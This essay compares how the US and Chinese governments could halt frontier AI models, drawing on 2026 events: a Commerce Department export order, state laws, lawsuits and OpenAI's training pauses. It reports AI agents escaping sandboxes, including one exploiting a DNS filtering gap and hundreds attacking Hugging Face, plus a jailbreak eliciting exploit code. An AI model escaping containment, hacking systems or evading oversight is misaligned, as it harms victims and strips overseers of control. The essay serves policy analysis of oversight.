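In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market in one evening, without any licensing law. People who defend Chinese control as a safety measure often argue that Beijing can stop a company with a phone call, while Washington would need a new law and would then have to defend it in court. The two governments are closer in their power to stop a model than this argument implies. They differ more in what they find out and in how long they could make a halt last.

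The main American restraints on frontier models so far include one that a company imposed on itself:

| Restraint | Who acted | Authority | Speed | Can anyone challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control law | Under 90 minutes to comply | Yes, but the order ended after 18 days |
| SB 53 | California | State law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days to report an incident | Yes, in court |
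| RAISE Act | New York | State law, from January 2027 | 72 hours to report an incident | Yes, in court |
| Suit against OpenAI | California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Filed about four months after the attack | Yes, OpenAI can contest it |
| Suit against five developers | Four nonprofits | Unfair competition law | No ruling in the first days | Yes, the developers can contest it |
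| Training pause | OpenAI | Its own decision | Alarm within 15 minutes | No outsider could enforce or extend it |

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

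On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

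Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but criticised the lack of standards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. It also treated a conversation with a model as an export of technology, although the user never sees the weights.

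The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Government and British testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic reports that CAISI judged them extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is right, the department had expert information about the model but based its action on something else.

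Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order completely on 30 June. According to DW, Lutnick said the order was lifted after Anthropic made commitments, including to look for security problems proactively. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech had sued on 23 June and asked for an injunction. The order ended a week later, far sooner than courts usually settle such a question.

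### State laws and the November lawsuits

Congress has not regulated frontier models. California and New York have, but neither state can refuse permission for a launch. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents. The New York legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure.

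These laws still cover AI companies' internal use of their models, which Chinese rules leave out. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk assessments sometimes cover internal use, where a model might get around the company's oversight. A California official can therefore receive a written account of a model that no customer has seen. However, the company does the assessment itself, and SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may not meet either condition.

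One such break-in led California to sue OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, for about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack. On 16 November he sued for an injunction and civil penalties under two laws much older and broader than SB 53.

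Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked the same San Francisco court for a far more drastic order, which would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. The suit seems unlikely to succeed in full, because a judge would have to find that a general consumer-protection law forbids an entire field of research. But it targets training itself, and private citizens brought it without asking anyone in government. No comparable case against a Chinese lab is known.

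### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has stopped its own training more decisively than either government has. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

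OpenAI ended that run for good. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The company's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, relied on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

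No official ordered any of this. The company had the information, could act at once and was willing to, at least for eleven days. But a voluntary pause does not bind competitors. When OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September, after its own models escaped, Anthropic had also paused non-essential training, the Beijing newspaper reports. Each company still decided what to stop and when to resume.

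### From training to withdrawal

| Stage | Beijing's power | What Beijing sees | Washington's power | What Washington sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Summonses, board seats and chip approvals, but no specific rule | No required reports | No specific law | Whatever labs publish or share |
| Internal use | The same informal pressure | No required reports | Perhaps export control over foreign staff | Little directly, though California gets risk summaries |
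| Domestic launch | Filing | Test accounts, used mainly to check content | Export letters, but no general licence | Early access that labs grant |
| Release of weights | Export controls, with automatic licences for open releases in the October draft | Basic details of a deal, but no test results | Export control before publication, probably little after it | Whatever labs share |
| Withdrawal | Removal of apps within days | Complaints and monitoring | Under ninety minutes in June | Reports from victims, rivals and researchers |

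Both governments are weakest at the training stage, where a halt would do the most good. Neither is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run because the model was dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report the largest runs to Washington, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Beijing has more ways to pressure a lab during training, but it can use them only if officials know which run to worry about.

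The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which shows that Washington can also restrict who uses a model inside the company that built it. Rozenshtein points out that barring these employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the model. An emergency order like this should exempt the people working on the fix.

Beijing clearly has more power than Washington to stop a model at launch. The CAC can hold a service back until it is satisfied, without anyone declaring an emergency. American officials test some models before release, but mostly by agreement. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July as government-mandated, while Anthropic calls for a shared standard that is still voluntary. If such previews become compulsory in practice, Washington will have gained the power to hold back releases much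 as Beijing did, through officials' practice and without a clear law.

Whether a government can get a model withdrawn depends more on the developer's business model than on the government's powers. The June order worked within hours because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Neither government could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Beijing has more power over its firms than Washington does, but several of the best Chinese firms publish their models' weights, which it can't recall. The leading American labs mostly sell access to their models, so even a government with weak legal authority can get a faulty one switched off.

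Willingness to stop a model follows a different pattern from the authority to do so. Chinese officials have often been willing to stop models at launch, but mostly because of what the models say. American officials showed that willingness in June over hacking, after the model had launched. When the concern is loss of control during training, the labs themselves have shown the clearest willingness to stop.

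### What Beijing could do that Washington couldn't

Beijing's main advantage is that it could make a halt last and apply it to every company. A Chinese court is unlikely to order the Cyberspace Administration of China to let a lab resume training. Officials could also impose the same limit on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on the same day. This would remove each company's strongest commercial reason to resist, which is that its domestic rivals would keep training.

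Chinese officials can keep founders in the country and stop a sale, as they did with Manus, so a Chinese developer would also find it hard to escape a halt by moving to Singapore. An American developer can't easily move its data centres either, but its founders can usually travel, raise money elsewhere and campaign publicly against the halt.

American courts are a weaker obstacle than this contrast suggests, particularly when the government cites national security. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal court in California blocked one such designation on 26 March, according to a brief in which Anthropic (2026) challenged another. But the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second on 25 September. Its judges had earlier said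 they would not lightly override the department's security judgements during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

These cases concern what the Pentagon buys, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the US government could stop a model. They suggest that it could probably hold one model back for a few weeks, and perhaps much longer if judges accepted its reasons. Halting every lab for several months would be much harder without Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026), but it has not become law.

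The courts also benefit safety, because a company that can challenge an order has a reason to publish its evidence, as Anthropic did when it listed the weaker models that could reproduce the exploit. If officials have made a mistake, it may become public before they repeat it elsewhere. A Chinese lab that received a mistaken order would have to argue its case privately with the agency that issued it.

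### Who finds out when something goes wrong

The best argument for the American system is that it exposes faults a censored system might hide. China's early handling of Covid-19 tests this argument. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates online about patients with an illness like SARS. On 3 January police reprimanded him, accusing him of spreading false statements. On 20 January a government expert publicly confirmed that the disease passed between people, and three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million.

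The lockdown shows how forcefully Beijing can act once it accepts that there is a danger, but the preceding three weeks show how suppressing information can delay the response. China already had a national system for reporting infectious diseases, built after the SARS outbreak of 2003, so a missing rule does not fully explain the failure. Wuhan's mayor said afterwards that he had needed authorisation before releasing information. Xi later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January, so part of the delay came after the leadership knew.

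A dangerous fault in an AI model would probably be easier to hide than the Covid outbreak in Wuhan, which filled hospitals with patients. Perhaps a few dozen engineers would see an agent escape from a lab's test environment, and they would know that their employer depends on officials for chips and launch approval and that their city wants the lab to succeed. But censorship does not hide everything. The Xiaomi crash became public quickly, apparently because people had died and the government could blame a product without blaming itself.

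Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that the leadership doesn't need a free press to be well informed, because state journalists write confidential reports for officials and regulators can demand files from any company. A lab might even be franker with a regulator that keeps secrets, because an admission would not end up in a lawsuit. Confidential reporting works well in aviation, but authorities there usually share the lessons with other airlines and protect the pilots who report mistakes. There is no sign that the CAC does either for AI labs. It apparently needed Anthropic's public report to learn that Chinese labs were sending customers' requests abroad. The best-known escape by a Chinese model, Kimi K3's, happened in a British test.

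The American record also has a large gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents were escaping. The company says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it, days later. The Attorney General's office also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

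These are one side's allegations, but if they are even roughly right, the public in an open society did not learn promptly what was happening inside a lab. The attack became public because it had a victim outside the company. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI could have kept quiet for much longer. It was already under investigation when it made its later disclosures, including the one about the September escape.

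Even so, nobody could silence Hugging Face, and no single official could close the matter. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta also quotes a warning from some of OpenAI's current and former employees about an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In Wuhan, one police station could stop a warning, whereas OpenAI would have had to keep its victim, its staff and fifteen state governments quiet.

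Publicity also helps other developers. Any lab that uses an offline copy of the web can now check whether its filter has the same DNS gap, including Chinese labs, because the Beijing newspaper described the escape in detail. There seems to be no similar public account of an escape inside a Chinese lab. Given how often escapes happen at OpenAI, they are probably not rare in China, so Chinese labs are probably either missing them or keeping them quiet.

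### Stopping a model while trying to win

The strongest objection to relying on Beijing is that it could decide to let a dangerous model go ahead even with perfect information and complete authority to stop it. The party-state wants China to catch up, and even its main AI safety framework ranks innovation first.

The same objection applies to Washington. Swenson notes that Trump wants to keep the American lead and has encouraged companies to police themselves. He praised the removal of constraints on AI developers in an executive order. Ten days later, his administration issued the order against Fable, withdrawing one of the most advanced American models from users worldwide.

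Fear of AI-enabled hacking may have outweighed the wish for speed. That would be encouraging, because it would show that a government in a race can still restrain its own side. Or the administration may have been using a safety power against a company it disliked. It was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. The later preview of OpenAI's models is some evidence against this second explanation, since it suggests that officials weren't interested only in Anthropic. Investors and engineers in China face much the same uncertainty about the government's motives when the CAC summons a company.

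Governments in a race do sometimes stop things, so the objection is too strong if it means they never do. Chinese regulators slowed the rollout of self-driving cars after the Xiaomi crash, even though they want the industry to lead the world. But governments that want speed seem to intervene only after a visible scare, and to prefer a quick repair to a long delay. The order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. The companies' own halts were shorter. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause lasted eleven days, while Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. Each of the American stops was much shorter than the three-month American lead over Chinese models.

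Adding a filter or repairing a network takes days or weeks. If a model had learned to deceive its testers, its developer might have to repeat months of training, and a rival could overtake it in the meantime. Beijing is better equipped to impose a delay that long on all its companies, but Washington is more likely to learn that one is needed. Holding back a leading domestic model for several months, over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, would be good evidence that either government is willing to act. Neither is known to have done so.
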